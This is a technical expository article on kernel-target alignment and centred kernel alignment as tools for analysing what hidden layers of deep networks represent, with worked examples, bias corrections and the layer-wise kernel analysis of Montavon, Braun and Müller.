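# Kernel-target alignment as a diagnostic of what hidden layers in deep networks represent

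## Kernels, hidden layers and the question of task-relevant structure

Kernel-target alignment measures how well a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two inputs, fits a classification task. Alignment is high when the kernel gives high values to pairs of inputs with the same label and low values to pairs with different labels. Machine-learning researchers introduced it in 2001 to choose between kernels for learning methods that need one. Researchers later applied it to deep neural networks. Each hidden layer moves some inputs closer together and others further apart, which in effect defines a kernel. Comparing that kernel with the labels shows how far the layer arranges its inputs according to the task.

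A deep network is a chain of functions, f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_1. The first layer, f_1, takes the input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, and each later layer takes the output of the one before it. In a simple network, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result. Training adjusts the weights until the output of the last layer matches the labels of the training examples. A layer's activations for an input are the vector it produces for that input, with one entry per unit and often hundreds or thousands of entries. The layers before the last are called hidden layers. The training data contain no target values for their activations, so any structure in those activations is a by-product of fitting the output to the labels.

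### From activations to a Gram matrix

An invented example illustrates the construction. A hidden layer with two units receives four photographs: a bright cat, a dark cat, a bright dog and a dark dog. Its activations are (2, 1), (−2, 1), (2, −1) and (−2, −1), respectively, so the first number depends on brightness and the second on species.

The simplest kernel on these vectors is the linear kernel, k(h, h′) = h·h′, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry and sums the products. Its values for every pair form a 4-by-4 table, the Gram matrix K.

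| | bright cat | dark cat | bright dog | dark dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bright cat | 5 | −3 | 3 | −5 |
| dark cat | −3 | 5 | −5 | 3 |
| bright dog | 3 | −5 | 5 | −3 |
| dark dog | −5 | 3 | −3 | 5 |

In this table, the bright cat is more similar to the bright dog (3) than to the other cat (−3). The layer distinguishes cats from dogs, but it distinguishes bright from dark more strongly.

The Gaussian kernel, k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2σ²), depends instead on the distance between the two vectors. It equals 1 when the activations coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ. With σ = 2, the bright cat has a similarity of 0.61 to the bright dog, 0.14 to the dark cat and 0.08 to the dark dog, the same ranking as before. Either formula gives a hidden-layer kernel, which takes two photographs as its arguments, passes them through the first few layers of the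 network and then applies the formula to the resulting activations.

### Components, labels and probes

A Gram matrix K for thousands of inputs is too big to read entry by entry, but its eigenvectors summarise it. An eigenvector u contains one value for each input and satisfies Ku = λu, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors, ranked by eigenvalue, are the kernel principal components, the main directions along which the inputs vary under that kernel. Each eigenvalue measures how much the inputs vary along the corresponding direction.

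For the linear kernel above, the leading component is ½(1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 16, and it separates bright from dark. The second component is ½(1, 1, −1, −1), with eigenvalue 4, and it separates cats from dogs. The remaining eigenvalues are zero because two units give only two directions.

The Gaussian kernel yields four nonzero eigenvalues from the same activations. The largest, 1.82, belongs to a component that takes the same value on every photograph. The brightness component has an eigenvalue of 1.39 and the species component 0.45. The constant component appears because the mean has not been subtracted. In *On Layer-Wise Representations in Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon (2013) deliberately left it in, arguing that centring has little effect when many components are used and may discard useful information. The smallest eigenvalue, 0.34, belongs to the pattern (1, −1, −1, 1), which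 groups the bright cat with the dark dog. No weighted sum of the two units produces that grouping, so the linear kernel lacks it. With more data, the leading components of a Gaussian kernel likewise vary slowly across the space of activations, and later ones add increasingly fine detail.

The labels also define a kernel. Coding the cats as +1 and the dogs as −1 gives the label vector y = (1, 1, −1, −1). The target kernel is the matrix yyᵀ, which has +1 wherever two photographs show the same species and −1 elsewhere. With several classes, each label becomes a row of zeros with a single 1 at the position of its class. These rows form a matrix Y, and the target kernel YYᵀ has 1 for a shared class and 0 otherwise. Kernel-target alignment compares K with the target kernel as a whole, by taking the cosine of the angle between the two matrices. The error curve e(d) instead measures how well the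 first d components of K predict the labels. In the example, the label vector lies wholly along the species component, which is the second component of the linear kernel. A predictor restricted to the first component can therefore do no better than chance, and one with two components makes no mistakes.

The best-known alternative to both is the linear probe. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) froze a network and trained a separate linear classifier to predict the labels from one layer's activations. They compared a set of these probes to thermometers placed at many points. On the four photographs, linear probes for species and brightness are both perfect. The species probe gives weight to the second unit and none to the first.

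### What the final accuracy leaves open

A network's accuracy on test data measures f as a whole. It does not show which of the functions f_1 to f_L arranged the inputs by class, or whether some contributed nothing to this. Alain and Bengio demonstrated the problem with a network of 128 layers, too deep to train normally on handwritten digits. When they added a connection that carried the input past the first half, the network trained, but probes along its length showed that the bypassed half stayed useless. Its weights were not zero, but no useful signal passed through. The falling training loss did not reveal this. Montavon, Braun and Müller had made a similar observation in *Layer-wise analysis of deep networks with Gaussian kernels* in 2010. They noted that deep networks sometimes perform reasonably well even when their first layers do something wrong, and offered their method as a way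 to find such faults.

Performance also cannot show whether a hidden layer reflects its task, because different hidden layers can produce the same outputs. In the example, dividing the species unit by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten leaves every output unchanged. But species' share of the layer's variation drops from a fifth to about a quarter of one percent, and the Gram matrix becomes almost purely a table of brightness. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out how far this freedom goes in two-layer linear networks. Any invertible matrix Q can transform the hidden layer if the outgoing weights absorb its inverse, and the solutions that best fit the training data allow nearly arbitrary hidden activations. As an example, they chose activations that trace the outline of an elephant. This freedom remained among solutions that generalised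 well or were robust to input noise, but robustness to noise in the weights removed it. Among the solutions with the smallest weights, the training data determine a unique Gram matrix. Whether a well-performing network's hidden layer reflects its task therefore depends on how the network got its weights, and has to be checked by examining the layer.

The methods for examining hidden layers came from research on kernels. In *On Kernel-Target Alignment* (2001), Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues proposed the alignment score as a guide to choosing and combining kernels before training a classifier. They suggested thinking of a kernel as an expert with an opinion on whether two points belong to the same class, and did not discuss neural networks. Braun, Buhmann and Müller (2008), in *On Relevant Dimensions in Kernel Feature Spaces*, then studied how label information is distributed among the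 kernel principal components. They proved that when the kernel suits the problem, a small number of leading components hold nearly all of this information, while the later ones contribute only noise. The number of leading components needed is the relevant dimensionality, which they estimated at 34 for a standard test problem with two banana-shaped classes. Montavon, Braun and Müller applied the idea to deep networks in a 2010 paper. In *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks* (2011), they extended it to more data and larger networks, building one Gaussian kernel per layer and repeating the analysis on each. Montavon's later thesis described the aim as richer feedback on training than an error estimate at the top layer can give.

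### Present, prominent, used

Researchers use these methods to look for task-relevant structure, meaning differences between activations that correspond to differences in the target. The phrase covers claims of quite different strength: that label information is present in a layer, that it is prominent there, or that the network uses it.

Presence is the weakest of these, and *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) divides it into encoding and decodability. A layer encodes a property if its activations share any appreciable information with that property, however tangled. Whether the property is decodable depends on a stated family of readouts and tolerance for error. For example, a nonlinear readout can recover the grouping of bright cat with dark dog from the two units, but a linear one cannot.

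Knowing that a hidden layer encodes information about the label tells us very little, because each layer computes its activations from the layer before and can never hold more of that information than the pixels did. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a picture of a lion and a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump contains at least as much information, but only the picture would help a person on the savannah. Even decodability by a linear probe does not always require training the network. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, decoded one simple property of the input from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98 percent accuracy.

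Prominence is how much of the variation in a layer goes with the label. A probe predicts a property from the activations. To measure prominence, Lampinen and colleagues instead predicted the activations from the property and recorded the share of variance explained. For the four photographs, that share is 80 percent for brightness and 20 percent for species, although probes read both without error. The gap can be much wider in trained networks. Their experiment used a small network with 32 binary inputs and two separate outputs. One output had to give the value of a single input (the easy feature), and the other had to give whether the sum of four different inputs was odd or even (the hard feature). The network learned both perfectly, on held-out data as well. *Representation biases*, a later discussion by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that an easy feature of this kind explained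 over half of the variance in the last hidden layer and a hard one only about 5 percent. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clean clusters, sorted entirely by the easy feature. The gap narrowed but did not close when the network was trained on the hard feature first.

Kernel methods bear most directly on this claim. A probe can use any direction that predicts the label, however little variance it has. The alignment score weights each component by its eigenvalue, and the error curve adds components in order of eigenvalue, largest first, so a label that lies in a low-variance direction scores badly on both even where a probe would predict it perfectly. Whether that is a defect depends on what one wants to know. For the hard feature above, a bad score would be seriously misleading, because the network plainly relied on that feature.

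Whether a network uses a property depends on its later layers. If the next layer in the example gives the species unit a weight of zero, species does not affect the network's output, even though the hidden layer's activations are unchanged. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) states that a network can use a property only if one can extract it from the activations, but that extracting it does not prove use.

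Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that networks can encode information their task doesn't require. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One version of the task used almost 70,000 sentence pairs, all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the answer. A small classifier still recovered the tense of new sentences from one such network with 82.8 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy was 82.9 percent for the same design trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When the simplest network started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell from about 84 percent to 60.

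The same thing happens in language models. In one condition tested in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer found the correct answer in 74 percent of the trials where the model had just answered incorrectly, compared with about 2 percent expected by chance.

Showing that a network uses the information in a hidden layer requires an intervention. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend removing or altering the information and checking whether later computations change as predicted. This is difficult because the removal must be both complete and selective, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work. If some of the information remains, the network may go on using it, and if other information is removed too, that loss may cause the damage. Probes and Gram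 matrices measure only the layer itself, so they cannot show whether later computations use the information.

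## How the alignment score is computed

Kernel-target alignment summarises a layer's activations on a set of labelled inputs as one number between 0 and 1. The centred form takes six steps to calculate.

1. Choose n labelled inputs that the network did not see in training.
2. Run them through the network and record the layer's activation vector for each one, h_1 to h_n.
3. Apply a kernel to every pair of vectors. This gives the Gram matrix K, with entries K_ij = k(h_i, h_j).
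4. Centre K by computing K_c = HKH, where H = I − 11ᵀ/n, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones. This subtracts from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adds back the mean of the whole matrix.
5. Form the target kernel T = yyᵀ from the labels and centre it in the same way, which gives T_c.
6. Multiply K_c and T_c entry by entry, sum the products, and divide by the lengths of the two matrices.

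The score is therefore

A = ⟨K_c, T_c⟩ / (‖K_c‖ ‖T_c‖),

where ⟨K, T⟩ is the sum of the products K_ij T_ij and ‖K‖ = √⟨K, K⟩ is the Frobenius norm, the length of the matrix when read as a vector of n² numbers. (Another matrix norm would weight the components of K differently.) A equals 1 when K_c is a multiple of T_c. It cannot fall below 0, because neither matrix has negative eigenvalues.

The original definition by Cristianini and colleagues does not use centring. With two classes, the length of yyᵀ is n, so their score simplifies to yᵀKy / (n‖K‖), the form used in *Learning Kernels by Alignment for Multiclass Bayes Classification* (Haule and Escudero, 2026). The paper also shows that the distance between the two matrices, once both are scaled to length 1, is √(2 − 2A), so raising the alignment is the same as moving the scaled kernel closer to the scaled target.

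The linear kernel has no settings, but the Gaussian kernel needs a width, which can sensibly be based on the data. For example, *MIRCID* (2026), a study of drug mechanisms, sets σ² to the median squared distance between training examples. With this width, multiplying all activations by a constant or rotating them doesn't change the score, but rescaling a single unit does.

Step 1 matters because training fits a network to particular examples, and the resulting alignment may not carry over to others. Cristianini and colleagues saw this when they adjusted a kernel to maximise its alignment on part of a breast-cancer data set. Using 20 percent of the labels, the adjustment raised the average alignment on those examples from 0.072 to 0.273 but lowered it on the rest from 0.081 to 0.034. With half of the labels, alignment on the rest rose from 0.084 to 0.181. *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning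 in Deep Neural Networks* (Canatar and Pehlevan, 2022) therefore scored each layer on both training and test sets.

The inputs also have to represent the population of interest. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), the error from random sampling shrinks as the sample grows, but the score from a skewed sample converges to a different value. For example, if the bright photographs in a sample were mostly of cats, a unit that tracked only brightness would align with the species labels.

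Computing the score takes only modest computation. For n inputs, the matrices have n² entries, whatever the width of the layer. *When More Foundation Models Means Less* (2026) used the score in a greedy search that adds one pretrained network at a time to a combination. With ten networks and 500 inputs, a complete search took under a second on one graphics processor.

### The score in terms of components

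The kernel principal components show what raises the score. Write K_c = Σ λ_i u_i u_iᵀ, with eigenvectors u_i of length 1, and let y be the label vector after subtracting its mean. The sum of the products K_ij y_i y_j is yᵀK_c y, which equals Σ λ_i (u_iᵀy)². The length of K_c is √(Σ λ_i²), or ‖λ‖ for short, and the length of yyᵀ is ‖y‖². Hence

A = Σ λ_i (u_iᵀy)² / (‖λ‖ ‖y‖²).

The factor (u_iᵀy)² / ‖y‖² is the share of the label vector's squared length that lies along component i, and these shares sum to 1. The factor λ_i / ‖λ‖ is the size of that component relative to all the others. The score is the average of these relative sizes, weighted by the shares. It is high when the labels lie along the largest components, and small components add little to it.

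A layer can have a low score even when the labels lie entirely along its leading component, because the score cannot exceed λ_1 / ‖λ‖. If ten components have equal eigenvalues and one of them matches the labels exactly, the alignment is 1/√10, or 0.32. Only a layer with a single direction of variation can reach 1 on a two-class task. Cristianini and colleagues also noted that the alignment can be higher when the eigenvalues are more peaked.

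For two classes there is also a geometric reading. Subtracting the mean from labels of +1 and −1 gives values proportional to 1/n₊ for the n₊ members of one class and −1/n₋ for the n₋ members of the other. *Insights from Classifying Visual Concepts with Multiple Kernel Learning* (2011) uses this coding for the ideal centred kernel. *Feature subset selection for kernel SVM classification via mixed-integer optimization* (2022) shows that, with such labels, the numerator of the alignment is the squared distance between the two class means. Putting the constants back in gives

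A = (n₊n₋ / n) · ‖m₊ − m₋‖² / ‖K_c‖,

where m₊ and m₋ are the class means in the space that the kernel defines. For a linear kernel, that is the space of activations itself. The score therefore compares the gap between the class means with the overall spread of the layer.

### Prominence without any change in accuracy

The four photographs from the introduction show how far this can depart from classification accuracy. Their species labels are y = (1, 1, −1, −1) and their brightness, which is irrelevant to the task, is s = (1, −1, 1, −1). Suppose that one hidden unit carries a·s and the other b·y, so that a and b set the strength of the two signals. The linear kernel gives

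K = a² ssᵀ + b² yyᵀ.

Both s and y already have mean zero, so centring leaves K unchanged. Its eigenvalues are 4a² for the brightness component and 4b² for the species component. All of the label vector lies along the second of these, and the formula reduces to

A = 4b² / √(16a⁴ + 16b⁴) = b² / √(a⁴ + b⁴).

| Brightness signal a | Species signal b | Alignment with species | Accuracy of a linear classifier |
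|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.243 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.707 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.970 | 100% |

A linear classifier can use the species unit and ignore the other one, so its accuracy is perfect in every row. The alignment quadruples because species accounts for more of the variation, so the score measures how prominent species is in the representation rather than whether it is present. Dividing the species unit by ten in the first row would lower the score to 0.0025, but the classifier would still be perfect. *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks* (2021) likewise reports that a representation built from Gaussian functions was linearly separable but had low alignment.

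The choice of kernel affects which groupings can have nonzero alignment. For the labels (1, −1, −1, 1), a grouping which the linear kernel does not capture, the layer with a = 2 and b = 1 has a linear alignment of 0. The Gaussian kernel with σ = 2 gives 0.23, not far below its 0.30 for species.

### Several classes and numerical targets

With C classes, the target kernel is YYᵀ, so the numerator becomes Σ λ_i ‖Yᵀu_i‖². The rest of the calculation stays the same. For two classes, yyᵀ and YYᵀ give the same centred score because centring makes one a multiple of the other. Without centring, the score in the first row of the table above would be 0.243 with yyᵀ and 0.171 with YYᵀ.

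With the multi-class target, a layer scores 1 only if it collapses each class to a point and places all the points at equal distances from one another. If a layer puts ten equally common classes at ten distinct points along a line, assigning each input to the nearest class mean makes no mistakes. The alignment is still only 1/√9, or 0.33, because the target has nine equally important directions and the layer has one. Scores for tasks with different numbers of classes are therefore hard to compare. The target also treats a cat as no more similar to a dog than to a lorry, so a layer that placed the two animals near each other would lose some alignment.

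Haule and Escudero avoid the multi-class target by splitting the task into C separate problems, each of which compares one class with the rest. They set the target to 0 for two inputs that both belong to "the rest", since such inputs need not be similar.

For regression, y holds numbers instead of class codes. After centring, an entry of yyᵀ is positive when two inputs have target values both above or both below the mean, and it is larger when those values are further from the mean. With a linear kernel, the numerator is proportional to the sum, over units, of the squared covariance between the unit and the target. Rescaling the target or adding a constant to it does not change the alignment score. With several numerical outputs, each one becomes a column of Y, and standardising the columns first prevents outputs with larger ranges from dominating the score.

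### Why centring matters

Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, argued that the original score is misleading without centring. In their example, a fraction α of the inputs lies at (−1, 0) with label −1, and the rest lie at (1, 0) with label +1. The kernel is k(x, x′) = x·x′ + 1, which equals 2 for two inputs at the same point and 0 otherwise. Any vertical line between the points separates the classes, so one would expect an alignment of 1.

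The uncentred score is √(α² + (1 − α)²), where α is one class's share of the data. It is 0.707 for balanced classes, 0.906 when one class makes up a tenth of the data, and 1 when all the data belong to one class. The centred score is 1 whatever the proportions of the two classes, as long as both are present.

The 1 added to the kernel lowers the alignment score. In the balanced case, it creates a component that takes the same value on every input and has the same eigenvalue as the component that separates the classes. This constant component adds nothing to the numerator but increases ‖λ‖ in the denominator.

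Cortes and colleagues also tested the two versions on five real data sets. For each data set, they measured the alignment of each kernel in a collection and correlated it with the accuracy of a predictor that used that kernel.

| Data set | Task | Correlation with accuracy, centred | Correlation with accuracy, uncentred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematics | regression | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Ionosphere | regression | 1.00 | 0.98 |
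| German | classification | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Spambase | classification | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Splice | classification | 0.95 | −0.45 |

On Splice, a DNA-sequence task, choosing the kernel with the highest uncentred alignment would tend to give a bad one. Centred and uncentred alignment hardly differ on three of the other data sets, so the empirical case for centring rests mainly on Splice. However, the two-point example shows that the failure is not peculiar to Splice.

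None of these kernels came from a neural network, but the problem should be common there because many networks use a nonlinear function whose output is never negative, which keeps the mean activation well above zero. In the four-photograph layer with a = b = 1, adding 1 to both units makes every activation non-negative. The next layer can cancel this shift by adjusting the constant it adds, but the uncentred alignment still falls from 0.707 to 0.316, while the centred score stays the same.

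Centring does not always alter the conclusion. *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2020) tracked the tangent kernel, which compares two inputs through the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights, and found that its alignment with the class labels rose during training with or without centring. Montavon's reason for leaving the mean in is also partly valid for the error curve, where a constant component only takes up one of the d components. In the alignment ratio, however, the same component lowers the score no matter how many other components there are.

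The score also depends on whether the mean is subtracted before or after the kernel is computed. Cortes and colleagues considered subtracting the overall mean from the kernel values, as in an ordinary correlation, but rejected it. HKH is equivalent to subtracting the mean from the underlying vectors, which matters for linear prediction. Subtracting the overall mean from the kernel values makes them average zero but doesn't necessarily center the vectors.

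### Two theorems and a faulty proof

Cristianini and colleagues supported their score with two theorems. The first concerns sampling error. For feature vectors of length 1, replacing one of the n examples changes the averages that enter the score by at most 4/n. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured alignment lies within

C √(8 ln(2/δ) / n)

of a fixed value, where C depends on the sample. The alignment measured on one random sample should therefore be close to the alignment on another. Cortes and colleagues pointed out that this fixed value is not quite the alignment of the whole population, because it is a ratio of averages over samples of size n. Their own theorem bounds the distance to the population score directly, for the centred version:

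|A_population − A_sample| ≤ 18β [3/n + 8 √(ln(6/δ) / 2n)].

Here β is at least 1 and grows when typical kernel values are small compared with the largest. The important part of the bound is its rate, 1/√n. The constants are too large for practical use. With 10,000 inputs, 95 percent confidence and β = 1, the right-hand side is above 1, so the bound rules out nothing.

The second theorem linked alignment to the error of a simple classifier called the Parzen window. This classifier labels a new input x by a vote, weighting each example's label in proportion to the example's similarity to x. Cristianini and colleagues stated that its error is at most 1 − A, plus terms that shrink as the sample grows, which would mean that high alignment guarantees low error.

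The 2001 proof was wrong. In *Two-Stage Learning Kernel Algorithms* (2010), Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh described their own bound as correcting a technical problem in the earlier one, and they identified the mistake in their 2012 paper. The proof implicitly assumes that the largest average squared similarity between one input and all the others equals the mean of these averages over all inputs. This holds only if every input has the same average, which Cortes and colleagues described as the trivial case of a constant kernel.

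Their replacement keeps track of the discrepancy. Let Γ be the square root of the largest average divided by the overall mean, now computed from the centred kernel. For two equally common classes, the error of the centred Parzen classifier is at most

1 − A/Γ.

The classifier produces a number for each input, and multiplying that number by the true label gives a margin, which is positive when the classifier is right. The margins average A, and none exceeds Γ, so at least a fraction A/Γ of them are positive. For regression, with targets scaled to mean zero and mean square 1, the squared error is at most 2(1 − A).

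These bounds make a high alignment good evidence that prediction from the layer is easy, provided that Γ is small, but a low alignment is no evidence that it is difficult. In the first row of the four-photograph table, Γ is 1 and A is 0.243, so the theorem allows an error of up to 76 percent, yet the Parzen classifier gets all four photographs right. The regression bound for that row is 1.51, which is higher than the error of 1 from always predicting the mean. A few inputs with unusually large activations can raise Γ considerably. With an alignment of 0.9 and Γ = 3, the classification bound allows an error of up to 70 percent.

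### Bias when activations outnumber inputs

Each diagonal entry of the Gram matrix is an input's similarity to itself, which is large whatever the layer has learned. Cristianini and colleagues noted that the diagonal receives too much weight in finite samples but judged the effect insignificant. The effect is harder to ignore in hidden layers with thousands of units.

Suppose a layer carries no label information and has far more units than there are inputs. If its units vary independently, the activation vectors of different inputs are almost perpendicular after centring, so K is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. The target kernel also has a positive diagonal, so the two matrices overlap. With C equally common classes, the centred alignment comes to √((C − 1)/(n − 1)), even though the true value is zero.

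| Number of inputs | 2 classes | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

For a two-class task the bias is small even with a few hundred inputs. With many classes it can exceed any real effect.

Most research on this bias applies the formula with a second kernel that comes from another network or a brain recording instead of from labels. In that setting, researchers usually call the score centred kernel alignment, or CKA. The bias is much worse there because two wide layers can both have Gram matrices close to the identity and so appear nearly identical.

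*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs by 1,024 features with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 features. An approximation quoted there gives a score of 0.07 for the narrowest matrix and 0.71 for the widest, although the matrices are unrelated. With real recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, shuffling the images did not change the uncorrected score.

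Language models pose the same problem because their layers are wide and researchers often use few texts. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) cites a method for tracing a model's origin that uses 200 inputs, and shows that unrelated random representations can look very similar at such sample sizes. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that adding noise to a representation could even raise the uncorrected score.

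The standard correction sets the diagonals of both matrices to zero and adjusts for the means in a way that suits the remaining entries. With K₀ and T₀ as the uncentred matrices without their diagonals, it replaces the inner product ⟨K_c, T_c⟩ by

h(K, T) = [tr(K₀T₀) + (1ᵀK₀1)(1ᵀT₀1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK₀T₀1 / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The corrected score is h(K, T) / √(h(K, K) h(T, T)). All three of the papers just mentioned report that this removes most or all of the spurious similarity. It also holds up when inputs are plentiful: *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) used 25,000 inputs for layers of 1,024 or 2,048 units, and its shuffled control scored at most 0.00054.

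The corrected score can be negative, and it is erratic in very small samples. For the four photographs with a = 2 and b = 1, the correction changes the score from 0.243 to −0.28. Without self-comparisons, each cat can be compared with only one other cat, which differs in brightness. Pairs of the same species therefore have a similarity of −3, compared with an average of −1 for pairs of different species. In a large sample from the same population, half of the same-species pairs would also share their brightness, and same-species pairs would be more similar on average than different-species pairs.

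Sampling units instead of using the whole layer introduces an opposite error. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, showed that the standard correction then underestimates the alignment, because the denominator still compares each sampled unit with itself. When the other kernel comes from fully known labels, their formula implies that the estimate shrinks by a factor of about

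1 / √(1 + (γ − 1)/Q),

where Q is the number of sampled units and γ is the effective number of dimensions in the full representation, (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i². With 50 units from a representation of 100 effective dimensions, the score would come out at 58 percent of its true value. This matters for brain recordings, which capture a small fraction of the neurons. In an artificial network one can simply record every unit. Chun and colleagues also derived an estimator that omits the repeated units as well as the repeated inputs.

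Some bias remains even after this, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) proved in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no estimator of CKA from sampled units can be unbiased in every case. In their construction, each unit of one system follows one of two response patterns, the first with probability p. The true score is p/√(2p² − 2p + 1), but the average result of any estimator is a polynomial in p, and no polynomial equals that expression over a whole interval. They recommend no single measure for all purposes, but show that the squared distance between two centred kernels, without the normalisation, does have an unbiased estimator. However, this distance depends on the overall scale of the activations.

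A more general safeguard is to measure the chance level directly. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeatedly shuffle the pairing between two representations and recompute the score. They set the calibrated score to zero if the observed value falls below a high percentile of the shuffled scores, and rescale higher values so that the maximum stays at 1. To apply this to a hidden layer and its labels, one shuffles the labels among the inputs, which leaves the layer's Gram matrix unchanged, including its diagonal.

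The same procedure can correct for reporting only the best of many layers. The highest of 50 chance scores will exceed a typical one, so deeper networks look better aligned just because they have more layers. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by also taking the maximum over layers in every shuffle. Earlier work had reported that vision and language networks grow more alike as they get larger. In Gröger and colleagues' analysis, the corrections removed most of that trend for measures that use the whole Gram matrix, such as CKA.

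Shuffling the labels gives a baseline score for a layer unrelated to the task. Raw pixels and layers with random weights are usually somewhat related to the labels, so attributing alignment to training also requires computing the score for the same network before training.

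## The layer-wise kernel analysis of Montavon, Braun and Müller

In their 2011 paper, Montavon, Braun and Müller describe a layer with a curve, e(d), instead of a single alignment score. The curve gives the prediction error of a simple model that uses only the layer's first d kernel principal components. They call a representation good if models built on it can be both simple and accurate. The model is simpler when d is smaller and more accurate when e(d) is lower.

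### Computing the curve

The 2011 procedure starts from a trained network and n labelled inputs. It applies the same analysis to every layer, counting the raw input as layer 0.

1. Run the inputs through the network as far as the chosen layer and record the activation vectors h_1 to h_n.
2. Pick a width σ from a short list and compute the Gram matrix K of the Gaussian kernel, without centring it.
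3. Find the eigenvectors u_1 to u_n of K, each of length 1, and put them in order of decreasing eigenvalue.
4. Keep the first d eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix U_d. Each row of U_d now describes one input by d numbers.
5. Fit a model that predicts the labels Y from these rows. For regression this is a linear model, whose least-squares coefficients are simply U_dᵀY. For classification it is a logistic model, which forms one weighted sum of the d numbers per class and converts the sums into probabilities.
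6. Record the error, which is the mean squared error for regression and the share of misclassified inputs for classification.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every σ on the list and every d of interest. For each d, keep the lowest error that any σ gave.

On a toy problem with twelve points in two classes, the error was 50 percent with one component, 25 percent with two or three, and zero with four or more.

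The model in step 5 has no penalty for large coefficients, so only the limit on d keeps it simple. That limit makes sense only if d is far below n. On the four photographs, for example, four Gaussian components can fit any labelling, including the one that groups the bright cat with the dark dog.

The two papers used different inputs. In 2010, Montavon and colleagues set aside 10,000 images that the network had not been trained on. They computed the components from 2,500 of them and measured the error on the other 7,500. The value of a new input x on component i is (1/λ_i) Σ_j k(x, x_j) u_ij, a weighted sum of its similarities to the 2,500 images. In 2011, they analysed the 10,000 images on which they had trained the network. Fitting and testing the simple model on all of them gave a lower bound for the error, and fitting it on one half and testing it on the other gave an upper bound. That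 split protects against overfitting by the simple model, but not by the network, which had been trained on the labels of both halves.

A model's complexity can also be measured by the number of training examples it needs or the number of support vectors (the training examples that fix the boundary in a support vector machine, a standard kernel classifier). The 2010 paper gives two reasons for counting components instead. First, the model with d + 1 components contains the model with d, whereas a larger support vector machine may drop examples that a smaller one used. Second, the leading components change little when the sample grows, which follows from the work of Braun and colleagues described below.

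### The choice of kernel and width

The error curve depends on what counts as simple, which the kernel determines. Under a Gaussian kernel, a task is simple if inputs with nearby activations tend to have the same label. Nothing in the kernel specifies that a digit stays the same digit when it moves two pixels to the left. Montavon and colleagues regarded this as an advantage, because if a task needs fewer Gaussian components at layer 3 than at the raw pixels, the network must have supplied the missing regularity. They also noted in 2010 that a kernel model of this kind cannot make up for a poor layer by using a better representation elsewhere in the network, so each layer is assessed separately.

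In the thesis, Montavon gives two further arguments. First, within a small region of activation space, the slowly varying leading components behave almost like linear functions, so one can analyse what a layer does there with ordinary linear algebra. Second, the Gaussian kernel adds up what happens in different regions. If the activations form clusters so far apart that the similarity between clusters is practically zero, the Gram matrix consists of one block per cluster, and its eigenvectors are those of the blocks. The number of components that the whole task needs is then the sum of the numbers that the clusters need, so it falls even if the network simplifies the task in only one cluster.

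The width σ sets how close two inputs must be to count as nearby. Montavon, Braun and Müller took their candidate widths from the distances between pairs of inputs at each layer. The 2010 paper uses nine quantiles of these distances, from the 1st percentile to the 99th. The 2011 paper uses only the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, because the width turned out to matter little. Since the widths are set relative to these distances, the overall scale of a layer has no effect, as is also true of a width based on the median distance. This is useful for comparing layers with different numbers of units or different nonlinear functions.

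They choose σ separately for each d because the best width typically shrinks as more components become available. Each point on a published curve is therefore the lowest error among the widths tried, and different points may come from different kernels. Choosing the width that minimises the reported error also makes the curve optimistic, although the effect should be small with three or nine candidates.

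Montavon did not centre the kernel, so the kernel's leading component is often close to constant across inputs. Montavon suspected that this component might carry information, and it does when each class has its own column of zeros and ones in Y. With C equally common classes, the constant component accounts for 1/C of the squared length of Y, and the model in step 5 has no separate intercept to replace it. When the labels are +1 and −1 in equal numbers, the constant component contributes nothing and delays the curve by one step. For the four photographs and σ = 2, species is the third component of the uncentred kernel and the second of the centred one.

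### How the curve changes from one layer to the next

The 2011 paper describes three ways in which a layer can alter the curve of the layer before it.

If the new curve is lower at every d, the layer has made the task easier for both simple and complex models, which is the desired result in a deep network. It has done this by moving label information into components that a small model can use.

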